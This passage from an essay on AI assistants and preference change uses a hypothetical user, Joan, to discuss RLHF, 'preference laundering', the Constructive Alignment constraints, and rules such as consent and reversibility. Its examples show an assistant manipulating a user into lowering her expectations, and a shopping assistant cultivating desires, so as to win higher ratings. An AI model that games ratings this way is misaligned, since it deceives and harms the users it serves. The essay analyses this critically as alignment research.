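| Helps her find a better job | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Persuades her to go on the retreat | 4 | 9 |
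| Persuades her to expect very little from life | 2 | 10 |

In the last row, the assistant spends a year telling Joan that ambition is foolish and that most friendships disappoint, until she is delighted with an evening in front of the television. The assistant gets the highest possible final rating for an outcome she would now consider a disaster. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that reinforces whatever leads to high ratings will reinforce lowering people's expectations if that raises ratings more easily than finding them better jobs.

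The rule that every self must gain would exclude this and the retreat, and might leave the better job as the best option. But under ParetoUD, the selves Joan could become also get a veto. If the new job has longer hours, the contemplative Joan would think it even worse than the old one. The assistant then couldn't help Joan get it, even if she never goes on the retreat and never becomes that self.

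Carroll and colleagues liken final ratings to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People pick which of a chatbot's answers they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. By the time they choose, any flattery, false confidence or missing information has already affected them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that RLHF may reward models for manipulating users. It finds only limited evidence on how much various factors will increase AI systems' ability to manipulate people, and mixed evidence on one of them, personalisation. Some studies found that tailoring messages to a person made them about three percentage points more persuasive, and others found little or no effect.

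*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one version of the problem "preference laundering". A system gradually leads a user to want what suits its own objectives, then satisfies her new wishes and appears to be serving her. If a shopping assistant taught Joan to want a new coat every month, its records would show that she got what she asked for and was satisfied.

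### Limits on how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran criticise ParetoUD because it would often tell an assistant to do nothing. They think that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should govern how they do it. Their assistant would try to improve a person's well-being, as far as it could estimate it, within five limits:

1. It shouldn't create too much conflict between her passing wants, her practical goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
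2. When she looks back, she shouldn't strongly prefer some other course that was readily available.
3. Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
4. The factual beliefs behind her preferences shouldn't become less accurate.
5. The less sure the assistant is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

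The limits partly make up for one another's weaknesses. If the assistant had persuaded Joan to expect very little, she would look back with satisfaction, so the change would pass the second limit. But her preferences would probably have moved too far for the third, and the assistant would break the fourth if it had misled her about her prospects.

However, the third limit can miss large changes because it compares only the person's average preferences with and without the assistant's influence. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to make Joan much more ambitious or much less. Her average ambition stays the same, so by this measure the assistant hasn't influenced her, even though it is certain to change her a lot. Designers could fix this by comparing the full range of preferences she might end up with instead of the average.

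The limits also need numbers. If the retreat would move Joan's preferences by five units on some scale, the assistant could suggest it under a limit of six units but not under a limit of three. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the scale, the limit or the baseline. They admit that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable for cases such as addiction. Left alone, an addict may come to want the drug even more, and a strict limit could then stop an assistant from helping him want it less.

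Critics can therefore object that whoever chooses the numbers is deciding how people should live. Kanwal and Tran accept that these are choices about values. The objection is fair, but it applies to the alternatives too. A designer who makes the assistant follow Joan's present ratings also makes a choice about values, by favoring who she is now over who she might become. The comparison of Bob with Diana suggests that no neutral formula exists.

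*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, proposes that some standards should be fixed for everyone. It argues that AI should aim to be competent and adapt to people's differing values, but only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and the law. These limits would stop an assistant from lying to Joan about the retreat, but they wouldn't help her choose between tax law and contemplation, since both are honest and legal.

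I think it matters more who chooses the remaining standards and when. A company that earns a commission on retreats has a reason to allow large changes. Joan could set the limits herself, before the assistant has had much chance to influence her. That favours her present self over the people she might become, but only her present self can be asked.

### Rules an assistant could follow

Until someone can measure preferences well enough to enforce such limits, designers will need simpler rules. The most obvious is that the assistant should get Joan's consent before doing anything likely to change what she wants. The assistant can learn something from her consent that it can't learn from her ratings. She may rate a contemplative life at 4 and still be glad to become someone who loves it, or she may find that idea horrifying. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly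 represent a preference about one's own preferences.

The assistant should ask Joan at the start what kinds of influence she would accept, because her consent means less if the assistant has already spent six months praising monasteries. She might say that she is happy for it to challenge her about how much she works, but that it should leave her religion alone. She can't foresee everything, so the assistant will sometimes have to ask again.

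Reversible arrangements protect Joan if she agrees and regrets it. She could take three months' unpaid leave instead of resigning, and rent out her flat instead of selling it. She loses little by doing this if she stays at the retreat, and it may save her career if she doesn't. But if the retreat removes her interest in the law, she won't want the job she kept open. Reversible arrangements therefore protect her better against a mistaken forecast than against a change in what she values.

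When Joan comes home, the assistant should wait before acting on her new ratings. Her wish to leave the law might be part of a passing state, and even an ordinary answer may be a lapse. If she gives her usual answer 80% of the time, the majority of three answers will match it about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. These figures hold only if the lapses are independent, so the assistant should ask over several weeks rather than five times on the evening she gets back. While it waits, it can still help with small things, such as finding somewhere quiet to sit in the mornings. But if it waits too long, staying in a job she has come to hate may make her miserable or lead her to abandon something she was right about.

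The assistant should also keep her old ratings, with their dates and circumstances, instead of overwriting them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. If the assistant has kept only her latest wish, it will order the burger without comment. If it treats her first instruction as permanent, she can never change her mind. With a record of both, it could remind her of what she said and why, and order the burger if she still wants it the next day. The record would also show a slow drift that neither Alice nor the assistant would notice week to week.

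Finally, the assistant could wait for Joan to bring up the retreat. This removes the easiest way for it to steer her, and if she asks about retreats without prompting, she probably has some interest of her own. But an assistant that never made suggestions could leave her stuck with what she already knows, like the obliging robot in Chan and colleagues' model. One compromise is for it to suggest small trials but wait for her to raise anything likely to change her life. It should explain why it is making each suggestion, and its training shouldn't reward it for how pleased she is afterwards, because that would again encourage it to make her easier to please.

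If I had to give up one of these rules, I would give up the last, because a suggestion does limited harm when Joan has agreed to hear it, can go back, and has her earlier views on record. Consent would be the hardest to give up, because the other rules help her notice or undo a change, but only consent lets her refuse it while she still has the values it would replace.

Suppose Joan asks about the retreat herself, agrees to the risk, takes unpaid leave and still rates the contemplative life at 9 a year later. The assistant should then help her live it, whether the retreat revealed that preference or created it, because it is what she wants now and she accepted in advance that this might happen. The assistant shouldn't record that she had always wanted to leave the law, or it might conclude that other lawyers who rate such a life at 4 are also mistaken about themselves, and start suggesting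 retreats to people who answered accurately.
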